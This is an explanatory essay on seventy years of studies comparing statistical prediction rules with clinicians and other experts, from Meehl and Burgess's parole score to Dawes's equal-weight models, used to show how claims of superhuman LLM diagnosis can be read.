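# How to read claims of superhuman AI, given seventy years of statistical models that beat clinicians

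## How statistical rules came to be compared with experts

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a book on whether an expert or a formula predicts more accurately when both have the same facts about a person and the same short list of possible outcomes. He had in mind decisions such as whether to admit an applicant to law school or release a prisoner on parole. Researchers have since run well over a hundred such comparisons, and the formula has usually matched or beaten the expert.

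The question has returned with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can answer free-form questions. Researchers now report that LLMs outscore physicians on tests of diagnosis, and some use the word "superhuman". Readers can learn a lot about judging these reports from the older wins over experts, but only if they know what kind of contest produced those wins.

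### Meehl's question

Meehl wrote during a dispute over whether statistics applied to individuals at all. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out both sides. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, no particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he will either reoffend or he won't, and a person who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered objections of this type by arguing that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience would be as useless as a statistician's table, because a doctor who picks a treatment that worked before is also relying on past cases, sometimes only two or three.

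Meehl's view ended up closer to Hill's. He granted that every case is unique but denied that this makes group rates useless for single cases. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on his work, nobody had significantly improved on his defence of this position in the half-century since.

Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, usually yes or no. Recht reports that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

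A psychiatrist assessing a patient gathers information, by interviewing the patient, reading the history and noting facial expressions, and combines it to reach a forecast. Meehl's other limit was to compare only the combining, so he assumed that both sides worked from the same information. If the psychiatrist had an hour's interview and the formula had only a test score, nobody could tell whether a difference in accuracy came from the interview or from how the information was combined.

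Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the two ways of combining facts to reach a conclusion. In clinical judgment, an expert considers the facts without a fixed procedure, possibly discussing them with colleagues. A mechanical method is any explicit procedure that always gives the same answer for the same facts. It need not be statistical. For example, a tax office uses a mechanical method when it grants a credit to everyone below an income threshold. Meehl was mainly interested in what he called actuarial methods, which base predictions on how often things happened in past cases. Here, "statistical rule" means such a method, a fixed formula or table based on past cases.

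In Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a formula that relied partly on psychiatrists' judgments predicted outcomes better than the psychiatrists did. As Grove and Meehl describe it, the formula used 30 items from each patient's history and psychiatric examination. Some were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were purely psychiatric interpretations of the kind the staff made every day, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman gave each item a fixed weight based on earlier studies and added them up to get a prognosis. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right about 90% of the time and the psychiatrists about 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.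 The formula's advantage came from combining the items the same way each time.

### Burgess's parole score

The earliest comparison that Meehl found came out of a parole scandal in Illinois. Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that escaping prisoners murdered a deputy warden in 1926, and that police who searched his office found letters showing that officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission of experts that included Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Burgess was not a statistician, and he sat in on a colleague's course to brush up on statistics. The commission published his parole score in its 1928 report.

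*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes Burgess's method. Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, and sorted the men into subgroups on each of 21 factors, including age, type of offence and work record. For each factor, a man earned one point if his subgroup had violated parole less often than the parolees overall, and no point if it had not. Burgess then added up the points, counting every factor equally, to give each man a score between 0 and 21.

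Schuessler reprints the resulting table, which covers 1,000 men. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one violated parole. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. In between, the violation rate rose with each step down the scale, from about 2% at 14 or 15 factors to 15% at 12, 34% at 10 and 67% at 5 or 6. The table counts every parole violation, including three minor ones among the 19 in the lowest group, whereas Recht describes the men who failed as having committed further crimes.

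Some of this regularity was bound to appear because, according to Schuessler, Burgess derived the points from the violation rates of the same men he then sorted in the table. Meehl himself called the result "postdiction". Grove and Meehl think the problem is negligible, partly because the sample was so large. But they also write that expert opinion decided which factors were favourable. If so, the table was a fairer test than Schuessler's account implies. Burgess's own label for the points, factors "above the average", fits Schuessler's account better.

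Burgess also had forecasts from prison psychiatrists. Meehl and Recht discuss two psychiatrists, while Grove and Meehl count three. Each psychiatrist classed men as likely to succeed on parole, likely to violate it, or doubtful. The percentages below show how often each kind of forecast came true.

| Forecaster | Forecasts of success that came true | Forecasts of violation that came true | Doubtful cases |
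|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Yes, number unknown |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Yes, number unknown |
| Score, forecasting success at 10 points or more | 86% | 51% | None |
| Score, forecasting success at 7 points or more | 76% | 69% | None |

Recht uses the 10-point cutoff, at which the score did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both kinds of forecast. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's own figures from the book, 76% and 69%, which match the table if the cutoff is 7 points. At that cutoff, the psychiatrists were somewhat better at picking out men who would succeed and clearly worse at picking out men who would fail, though the men and their points are the same in both versions. A score like this only ranks people by risk. Someone still has to choose the cutoff, and where it should go depends on whether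 it is worse to hold a man who would have behaved or to release one who will not.

Meehl still thought it safe to favour the score, because the psychiatrists could set aside doubtful cases while the score had to classify everyone. This is reasonable, since the cases an expert sets aside are probably the hard ones.

The score beat the psychiatrists but still did not forecast very well. The table's figures add up to 285 violators in 1,000 men, so forecasting success for every man would have been right 71.5% of the time. The score was right for about 72% of the men with a cutoff of 10 points and about 76% with a cutoff of 7. Schuessler found the same weakness across the whole field, citing an analysis in which 22 published parole tables cut errors by an average of only 16% compared with applying the overall rate to everyone.

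Fixed arithmetic also did not make the inputs neutral. Recht notes that Burgess hoped his method would be fairer and less political than the parole board. Stevenson and Cox stress that Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society. They list race or nationality among his factors, along with a "social type" whose categories included "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well". Nearly all the information dated from around the time of sentencing, so a prisoner could do little to change his score. Meehl compared ways of combining facts, which leaves open whether they were the right facts to collect.

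### Testing computers on difficult cases

Medicine developed a separate way of testing machines. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published an article in *Science* on how logic, probability and value theory could help explain physicians' reasoning. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, ranks it as the most important article on the subject before 1960. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, credit Ledley and Lusted with proposing that diagnostic computers be tested on complex written cases, the standard the field has followed since.

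The favourite source of such cases is the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s series of clinicopathological conferences, in which a physician reasons through a hard case before the journal gives the diagnosis. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the developers of INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program at the University of Pittsburgh, tested it on especially difficult cases, many of them from published conferences of this kind. LLM researchers still use the journal's cases. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model included the right diagnosis in its first ten suggestions for close to 60% of them. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) also draws on the journal's material and cites the 1959 article.

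A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. The journal's cases are now used as one. To score answers, researchers need a reference standard, which is whatever they take to be the right answer. For the journal's cases it is the published diagnosis, and for Burgess it was an entry in a parole record. In Wittman's study it was the opinion staff reached at a meeting after treatment. Grove and Meehl suspect that this made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were, because their colleagues were in effect grading their forecasts.

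The human baseline is the group of people researchers compare a system with, and the conditions under which those people took the test. Meehl's question cannot be asked without one, but benchmark studies can leave it out, and Brodeur and colleagues observe that most studies of LLMs in diagnosis had done so. They think the omission was defensible while machines did badly, because a program's poor performance was clear without a physician's score. Their own study included hundreds of physicians and reported that models from OpenAI's o1 series, released in late 2024 and since replaced, performed at a "superhuman" level. A superhuman claim, in this sense, is a report that a system scored higher than a human comparison group on some test. Readers cannot tell from the word who was in the group or what the test left out.

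Diagnosing a difficult case also differs from the problems Meehl studied. Parole has two outcomes, and whoever builds the formula knows both in advance. A puzzling patient could have any of a very large number of diseases, and the physician has to think of the right one before judging how likely it is. That is much closer to the open-ended work Meehl left to experts. So the long record of simple formulas beating experts cannot settle whether an LLM should beat physicians at diagnosis, and an LLM that does so has done a task for which Burgess's score could not be used.

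Meehl's distinction between gathering information and combining it carries over directly. By the time a case appears in a journal, physicians have examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which findings to print. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* acknowledges that this format differs in important ways from what a clinician faces when a patient first arrives. A test on written cases therefore measures mostly how well the machine interprets facts that other people have gathered, even when the machine is far more capable than a 21-item checklist.

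A reader who meets a superhuman claim needs to know what the win means, given the people, the answer key and the tasks involved, and whether it will change what practitioners do. Burgess's score had an unusually good start in practice, because several Illinois prisons adopted it within a few years and officials used versions of it for decades. But Illinois was the only state using such an instrument until the 1960s. In 1996, after 66 years of findings in favour of statistical rules, Grove and Meehl reported that most professionals still made their predictions by clinical judgment.

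## What seventy years of comparisons found

Grove and Meehl based their 1996 conclusion mostly on a collection of 136 studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). On average, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, neither was clearly more accurate.

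### Choosing and scoring the 136 studies

The team looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that reported how well an expert and a mechanical method each predicted something about human health or behaviour. Some concerned medical diagnosis. Many others concerned how people would behave or cope, such as whether they would violate parole, finish training, do well in a job or adjust to prison. The experts included psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers and members of parole boards and admissions committees, and their relevant experience ranged from none to many years.

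According to Grove and Meehl, the team excluded studies that tested the two methods on different people, because one method might have had the easier cases. It also excluded comparisons in which experts could decline to predict while the rule had to classify everyone, and studies that reported no significant difference between the methods without giving accuracy figures. This last exclusion probably removed some ties, so ties may be slightly more common in the full literature than in the collection.

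Some studies measured accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions, others as a correlation between prediction and outcome. The team converted everything to one scale, on which zero means the two methods were equally accurate. For percentages, the usual conversion takes the arcsine of the square root, which turns a hit rate of 50% into 0.785 and one of 60% into 0.886, a difference of just over 0.1. The team counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a win and anything smaller as a tie, a cutoff they call somewhat arbitrary. At high hit rates, a smaller gain in percentage points counts as a win, so a rule that was right just over 95% of the time would beat an expert who was right 90% of the time.

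The studies contained 617 comparisons in all. Most had several, because researchers often tested several formulas against several groups of judges. The team used the median difference to represent each study. The formula did better in 64 studies, the expert in 8, and they tied in 64.

Those counts, 47% for the rule and 6% for the expert, match one end of each range in the 2000 paper. The ranges arise because the counts depend on how the analyst treats studies with many comparisons and how large a difference has to be to count. For example, one 1965 study of a personality test compared a very large number of formulas with novices and experts. It has far more weight in an analysis that counts every comparison than in one that counts each study once. Even with the lowest figure for rules and the highest for experts, rules won about twice as often.

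Grove and Meehl call the literature "almost 100% consistent", which is true only if ties count in favor of the rule. They argue for counting them that way because a rule is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they also describe an automated interpretation of a personality test that cost about $30 per case, while most clinicians they had observed needed 10 to 40 minutes, or about $5 to $20 of their time at around $30 an hour. A comparison of accuracy alone should not count ties for either method.

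The team had hoped to find areas in which experts do better, but found none. The eight studies in which experts did better had no field or type of expert in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the extra information the experts often had. More experience or training made almost no difference to how well experts did compared with the rule.

The scale also doesn't measure how accurate either method was in absolute terms. A rule can be the more accurate method even when both are poor, as Burgess's parole score was.

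### Mental health, hiring and admissions

A 2006 meta-analysis in *The Counseling Psychologist* compared statistical methods only with predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew on 56 years of research and included 67 studies, which yielded 92 effect sizes (standardised measures of the gap between the two methods). Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. They were 13% more accurate in the strictest set, which had 48 effect sizes, so the advantage did not come from the weaker studies.

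The 2006 review differs from the 2000 paper on one point. Grove and colleagues found that rules kept their advantage whatever the task, the type of judge or the kind of data. The 2006 review found that accuracy varied with the type of prediction, where the data were gathered, the type of formula and how much information the clinicians and the formulas each had. It also advised counsellors on when they could rely on their own judgment.

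Hiring produced some of the largest gaps between statistical models and experts. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of employers and universities. The researchers matched the information available to the models and the experts as closely as they could, and where it differed, the experts had more.

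Kuncel and colleagues report their results as correlations, where 0 means the predictions carry no information about the outcome and 1 means they track it perfectly. A formula fits the cases used to build it better than it will fit new ones, so they adjusted for this in two ways. The lower estimate is for an organisation that applies the weights from one group of applicants unchanged to the next. The higher one is an upper limit for an organisation that keeps refining the weights as data come in.

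| Outcome | Samples | Formula, higher estimate | Formula, lower estimate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The paper's headline figure for job performance is an improvement in prediction of more than 50%, based on the higher estimate. The lower estimate gives 43%. Squaring the correlations shows that the formula explains about 19% of the variation between workers and the experts about 8%, so the formula predicts far better but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

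For career advancement and the other academic results, the formula's advantage disappears under the lower estimate. Before any adjustment, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, sometimes by very little. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

Kuncel and colleagues think their figures understate the real gap, because they could not correct for errors in measuring performance or for the lack of performance data on applicants who were not hired. They acknowledge that unpublished studies could have changed their results, though they expect that most of those studies would have favoured formulas.

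### Doctors at the bedside

Experts have done much better in medical diagnosis. Emergency departments use many small rules, often called decision aids or clinical prediction rules, that turn a few findings into a risk level or a recommendation, such as whether to order an X-ray. In 2017 Schriger, Elder and Cooper examined how often researchers had compared such aids with doctors, using all 2,060 research articles that *Annals of Emergency Medicine* published from 1998 to 2015.

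The abstract by Schriger and his co-authors, which appears in JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017), reports that 171 of the articles they examined evaluated a decision aid. Forty of these used existing databases, so nobody could have asked a doctor for a judgment at the time. Of the other 131, only 15 compared the aid with doctors' unaided judgment. Schriger and his co-authors found six more comparisons in other publications. The aid did better than the doctors in two of the 21 comparisons.

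According to ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018), doctors clearly did better than decision aids in six of 21 comparisons, and the aids did better in two. One of those two aids was a neural network that forecast outcomes for patients with chest pain but was too unwieldy for wide use. The other was the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which identifies patients who need neck imaging after an injury.

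The C-Spine Rule's win over doctors is less clear than it sounds. *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023), an emergency physician's written version of a talk, reports that the rule caught every neck injury while the doctors caught 92%, but that the doctors correctly cleared 54% of the uninjured patients and the rule only 44%. The researchers counted a patient as cleared if the doctor put the risk of injury below 5%. With a stricter cutoff, the doctors would have missed fewer injuries and cleared fewer people. On a measure that covers all possible cutoffs, the rule was still somewhat better.

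Twenty-one comparisons is a small sample, and most come from one journal. ACEP Now warns against assuming that the untested aids are equally weak. Morgenstern, by contrast, suspects that researchers are less likely to publish a comparison their own rule has lost. Nobody can check either view without the missing comparisons.

Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) searched more widely for *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* and found 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, ankle fractures and appendicitis. Each study tested a rule and doctors on the same patients, and the rule had to have been developed on a different group.

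They judged each method by how many patients it cleared, since clearing a patient can save further tests, and by what share of those patients actually had the disease, rather than by a single accuracy score. A rule that clears more patients without missing more disease is an improvement. The 46 comparisons came out as follows.

| How the rule did against the doctors | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Better on one measure, no worse on the other | 9 |
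| About the same on both | 17 |
| Better on one, worse on the other | 4 |
| Worse on one, no better on the other | 15 |
| Worse on both | 1 |

No rule was better on both measures. In five of the comparisons, the doctors had access to the rule's result when they made their judgment.

Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to the cutoff each method used to separate sick from well. For example, in a 2005 study of 607 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, doctors cleared 73% of the patients, and 6.3% of those had a clot. The Wells score, a points system for this condition, cleared 54% at its strictest cutoff, and 4.0% of those had a clot. At a looser cutoff it cleared 74%, and 5.5% of those had a clot, which is close to the doctors' result. As with Burgess's score, someone has to choose the cutoff, and here a stricter one catches more clots but requires more scans.

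Doctors' cutoffs also depend on what researchers ask them. A doctor might say that an ankle is probably not broken but still want an X-ray. Some studies recorded the diagnosis, others the decision to test or treat, and others an estimated probability that the researchers then split at 15% or 20%.

### Why the two records differ

The most likely reason is that the rule uses a handful of findings, while a doctor at the bedside has those findings, the rest of the examination and a view of how ill the patient looks. Morgenstern adds that researchers often build a rule by asking experienced doctors which findings matter and then keeping the few that predict best. Such a rule contains part of what doctors already consider. The Wells score even includes the doctor's own opinion on whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis. A rule can still beat doctors by weighing those findings better or by reminding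 a doctor of one, but it starts with less information.

The experts in Grove's collection also usually had more information, and it seldom helped them, so more information cannot be the whole explanation. The kind of information probably matters. A school counsellor's extra information might be an interview and a personality questionnaire, which bear less directly on how a student will do than a physical examination does on whether a bone is broken. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse against rules when the data included a clinical interview.

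The tests also differed. In 33 of the 46 comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected, doctors recorded their findings on a structured form, which can make their diagnoses more accurate. In studies of ankle injuries and sore throats, doctors often knew that every patient would get an X-ray or a throat swab anyway, so they risked little by calling a patient healthy. In two of the three ankle studies, doctors seemed better than the Ottawa ankle rules at avoiding unnecessary X-rays. But what doctors say they would do in a study can be quite different from what they do on a shift. In a French randomised trial, emergency doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients without the rules and 79% with them.

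Other flaws favoured the rules. Researchers often worked out a rule's result afterwards from patient records, and Sanders and colleagues usually could not tell whether those researchers already knew the diagnosis. They judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Their review is good evidence against a general claim that rules beat doctors at diagnosis, but weaker evidence about any particular rule.

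Later studies support the same conclusion, at least those selected by Morgenstern, a critic of these rules. In a 2018 study of children with head injuries, doctors matched the best-known rule at catching important injuries and would have ordered fewer scans. Two other rules would have doubled or tripled the number of scans and missed more injuries.

### Whether the contests were fair to experts

Clinicians have long objected that the older comparisons were unfair to them. Grove and Meehl answer that no study gave the rule more information than the expert, and most gave the expert more. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, along with further test scores, an interest inventory, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's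 life, notes from a preliminary interview and an interview of their own. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, but did worse for men. Their predictions for men had a correlation of 0.35 with actual grades, compared with 0.45 for the formula.

This answer is convincing about the studies in which experts lost, because extra information cannot explain a defeat. It also means many of the ties were not strictly tests of how well people combine facts. A counsellor who needs an interview and a dozen more scores to match a two-input formula may be combining facts badly and making up for it with the extra information.

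Individual clinicians often say that the results describe the average practitioner and not them. Grove and Meehl reply that if 20 studies tested five clinicians each, and one or two of the 100 beat the formula, a clinician who claimed to be one of them would need a record of past predictions to show it.

Another objection is that a formula from one clinic may fail in another. Grove and Meehl think a formula with a 20% advantage could lose 10% in the move and still be ahead. This argument works for rules with a big lead, but the average lead in the 2000 analysis was only about 10%, and many of the medical rules have no lead. The San Francisco Syncope Rule, meant to identify fainting patients who are in danger, caught 96% to 98% of them in its developers' studies. Morgenstern reports that it caught closer to 90% in three outside tests and 74% in another.

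The hardest objection concerns what psychologists call the broken-leg case, in which the expert can see a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not include. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would overrule the formula, and clinicians argue that facts like this are common among their patients.

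Grove and Meehl argue that experts tend to be wrong when they override a rule, because experts are hardly ever more accurate than the rule overall. When a question has a yes-or-no answer and the expert and the rule disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 20 cases out of 100 and the expert is right in 10 of those, they are equally accurate. If the rule is 10 percentage points more accurate, the expert was right in only 5 of the 20. Grove and Meehl's conclusion follows for the studies the rule won, but in the large share of studies that ended in a tie, experts who departed from the rule must have been right about as often as wrong.

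Grove and Meehl accept that the arithmetic combines two kinds of disagreement. Sometimes an expert overrules the formula because of a special fact, and sometimes the expert has only weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. Overrides of the first kind could be right most of the time, but mistakes of the second kind could hide this in the total. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They thought that if research confirmed this pattern, clinicians should learn to overrule a formula only occasionally, when the reason is as plain as a leg in a cast.

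## Why a simple rule can beat an expert

Grove and Meehl trace the rules' advantage to two weaknesses in human judgment. People do not give each fact the weight that would predict best, and the weights they use vary from one case to the next. Meehl compared this to guessing that a heap of groceries comes to about $17 when the clerk can add up the prices.

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. He has learned from experience which facts matter, such as earlier attempts or access to a weapon. But he is sometimes bored, tired or ill, so he can give different ratings to two callers with the same facts. These differences have nothing to do with the callers, so they can only make his predictions less accurate. Goldberg wanted to know whether a researcher could keep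 the psychologist's way of weighing the facts and remove the inconsistency, without first finding out which callers had died.

### An equation for the expert's accuracy

In 1964 Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues published an equation that separates wavering from poor weighting. Psychologists call it the lens model equation, and Goldberg uses this version:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

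Accuracy is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcomes. To get the other terms, a researcher finds two weighted sums of the facts the expert saw, one that best fits the outcomes and one that best fits the expert's judgments. The second sum serves as a model of the expert.

- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the sum fitted to them. It measures how far a weighted sum of these facts can predict the outcomes at all.
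- **Rs** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the model of the expert. It falls below 1 when the expert wavers, and also when the expert uses the facts in some way that a sum cannot copy.
- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is high when the expert weighs the facts roughly as the outcomes require.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, in the outcomes and in the expert's judgments. It is above zero when the expert tends to be right in departing from his or her own usual formula.

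Suppose that G is 0.9, Re and Rs are both 0.7, and C is zero. The expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.44. The model of the expert applies the same weights consistently, so its Rs is 1 and its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.63. The best possible weighted sum would reach 0.70. The expert therefore loses 0.19 by applying the weights inconsistently and only 0.07 by having them slightly wrong.

Replacing the expert with the model discards everything in the expert's judgment that isn't a weighted sum, including any insight. In this example the two square roots multiply to 0.51 and the expert has to make up a gap of 0.189, so the expert beats the model only if C is above about 0.37. For that to happen, the part of the expert's judgment that the formula leaves out has to contain a good deal of real information.

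### Models that beat the people they copy

Goldberg tried this on data that Meehl had collected on 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Meehl had chosen the task because MMPI users believed that diagnosis depended on the pattern among the scores. If they were right, a plain sum should have been a poor substitute for an expert.

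For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to the ratings without using the diagnoses, then checked both the ratings and the sum against the diagnoses. The sum was more accurate than the psychologist's own ratings for 25 of the 29 psychologists. (Later accounts differ. Dawes, discussed below, says 26, and Grove and Meehl say all 29, which is true only for the 200 patients from one of the seven settings.) The models also did well on patients not used to build them. When built on a tenth of the patients, they beat the psychologists on the other nine tenths in 72% of comparisons.

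The improvement was small. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which gave a correlation of 0.35, and a model of this average did slightly worse. The lens model terms explain both results.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
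| Re | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| C needed to beat the model | about 0.13 | about 0.09 |
| Accuracy of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Averaging 29 opinions cancels most of the inconsistency in individual judgments, so the model had little left to remove. The averaged ratings also kept a little insight that a weighted sum could not copy, which put them slightly ahead. A panel can therefore match or beat a model of its members, but only if every member judges every case.

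Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that studies consistently find only the part of judgment that a weighted sum can copy is related to outcomes. Goldberg's data are slightly more favorable to the experts. C, the correlation between the parts of the judgments and the outcomes that weighted sums miss, was positive on average in six of the seven settings. In the setting where it reached 0.19, the typical psychologist beat the model, with a correlation with outcomes of 0.20 against 0.13. The experts did have some insight that the model missed, but it was usually too small to make up for the noise in their judgments.

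According to Grove and Meehl, researchers have since found the same effect in 15 studies on a variety of tasks. In one apparent exception, Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out the 30 firms in a list of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of them 72%. Some of the financial ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat their officers. The result depended on how the analyst prepared the numbers, so this study is weak evidence for either side.

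Goldberg's figures also show that the psychologists lost more accuracy through poor weighting of the scores than through inconsistency. Making the typical psychologist consistent raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31. Replacing the psychologist's weights with the best ones would have raised it to 0.46. Even a formula that only added three of the scores and subtracted two reached 0.44, better than any of the 29 psychologists.

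### Why crude weights are good enough

If a model of an expert beats the expert, it might be because the model captures the expert's skill in weighing facts. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, tested this by replacing the experts' weights with random ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares the results in five studies. For each study, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 formulas with weights of random size, but made each fact count in the right direction, so that a higher test score always raised a student's predicted grades. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

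| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
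| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than those models every time. So the experts' particular weights added little to the models' accuracy. The models worked because the experts knew whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction, and because a formula treats every case the same way. Some of the evidence is thin. For instance, the judges' score of 0.19 for faculty ratings comes from only 23 students, because the admissions committee had changed its rating scale.

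Dawes explains the success of crude weights partly by the fact that formulas with different weights often make similar predictions. If two facts, X and Y, are unrelated and measured on the same scale, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double make predictions with a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as test scores and school grades might, the correlation between the predictions rises to 0.93. As long as every fact counts in the right direction, weights that are some way from the best ones produce almost the same ranking.

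Weights fitted to data also contain errors, because with few past cases the fitting process treats accidents of those cases as patterns. Dawes puts the break-even point at 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula. Below that, equal weights usually predict new cases better. The Illinois and Oregon judges predicted grades for 90 students from 10 facts, or nine students per fact, and equal weights predicted better than fitted ones. The MMPI study had 861 patients and 11 scores, or 78 patients per score, and fitted weights predicted much better.

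A simple sum can predict well even when the true relationship isn't additive. In the ellipse study, the experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying its features together in pairs and adding the products. The judgments of people who had practised with feedback had a correlation of 0.84 with the true values. An equally weighted sum of the features reached 0.97, even though it was the wrong kind of formula. The sum came close because increasing any one feature always increased the ellipse's value. Adding fails when an increase in a feature raises the outcome in some cases and lowers it in others.

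Someone has to put the facts on a common scale before adding them. A school grade between 3.0 and 4.0 would barely affect the total if added to a test score between 500 and 800. This may partly explain why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well against experts than fitted formulas did.

Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing and recording facts but bad at combining them. His best example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. Pathologists examined each patient's biopsy, rated it on nine features they thought important, and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived. A formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings did predict survival, though only modestly, so those ratings contained useful information that was missing from the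 overall ones.

Outcomes can still be hard to predict when a formula beats an expert. When Dawes told a dean that a formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was about 0.4 and the committee's about 0.2, the dean answered that twice nothing is nothing. Dawes replied that the formula explained 16% of the variation and the committee 4%, and that nobody had shown the other 84% to be predictable at all. In another example from Dawes and colleagues, a great deal may depend on which old friends a parolee happens to meet in his first days out of prison, which neither a parole board nor a formula can predict. In the lens model, Re is low when the recorded facts predict the outcome poorly, and a low Re limits the accuracy of any weighted sum.

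### Scoring by averages

The studies described so far explain the rules' success by what people do badly. Recht uses standard decision theory to argue that the rules would have an advantage even without these human weaknesses, because of how researchers measure performance.

Sort the patients into groups whose records are identical. In one such group, a fraction q of the patients will have the outcome. Under Meehl's ground rules the forecaster sees only the record, so everyone in the group gets the same forecast, p. Let S(p, 1) be the score for forecasting p when the outcome happens, and S(p, 0) the score when it does not. The group's average score is

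q·S(p, 1) + (1−q)·S(p, 0)

The forecaster's overall score is the average of these group scores, weighted by group size, and it includes nothing about any individual. Once the scoring method is fixed, the best forecast for a group depends only on q, a rate that someone can estimate by counting past cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines the best way to predict.

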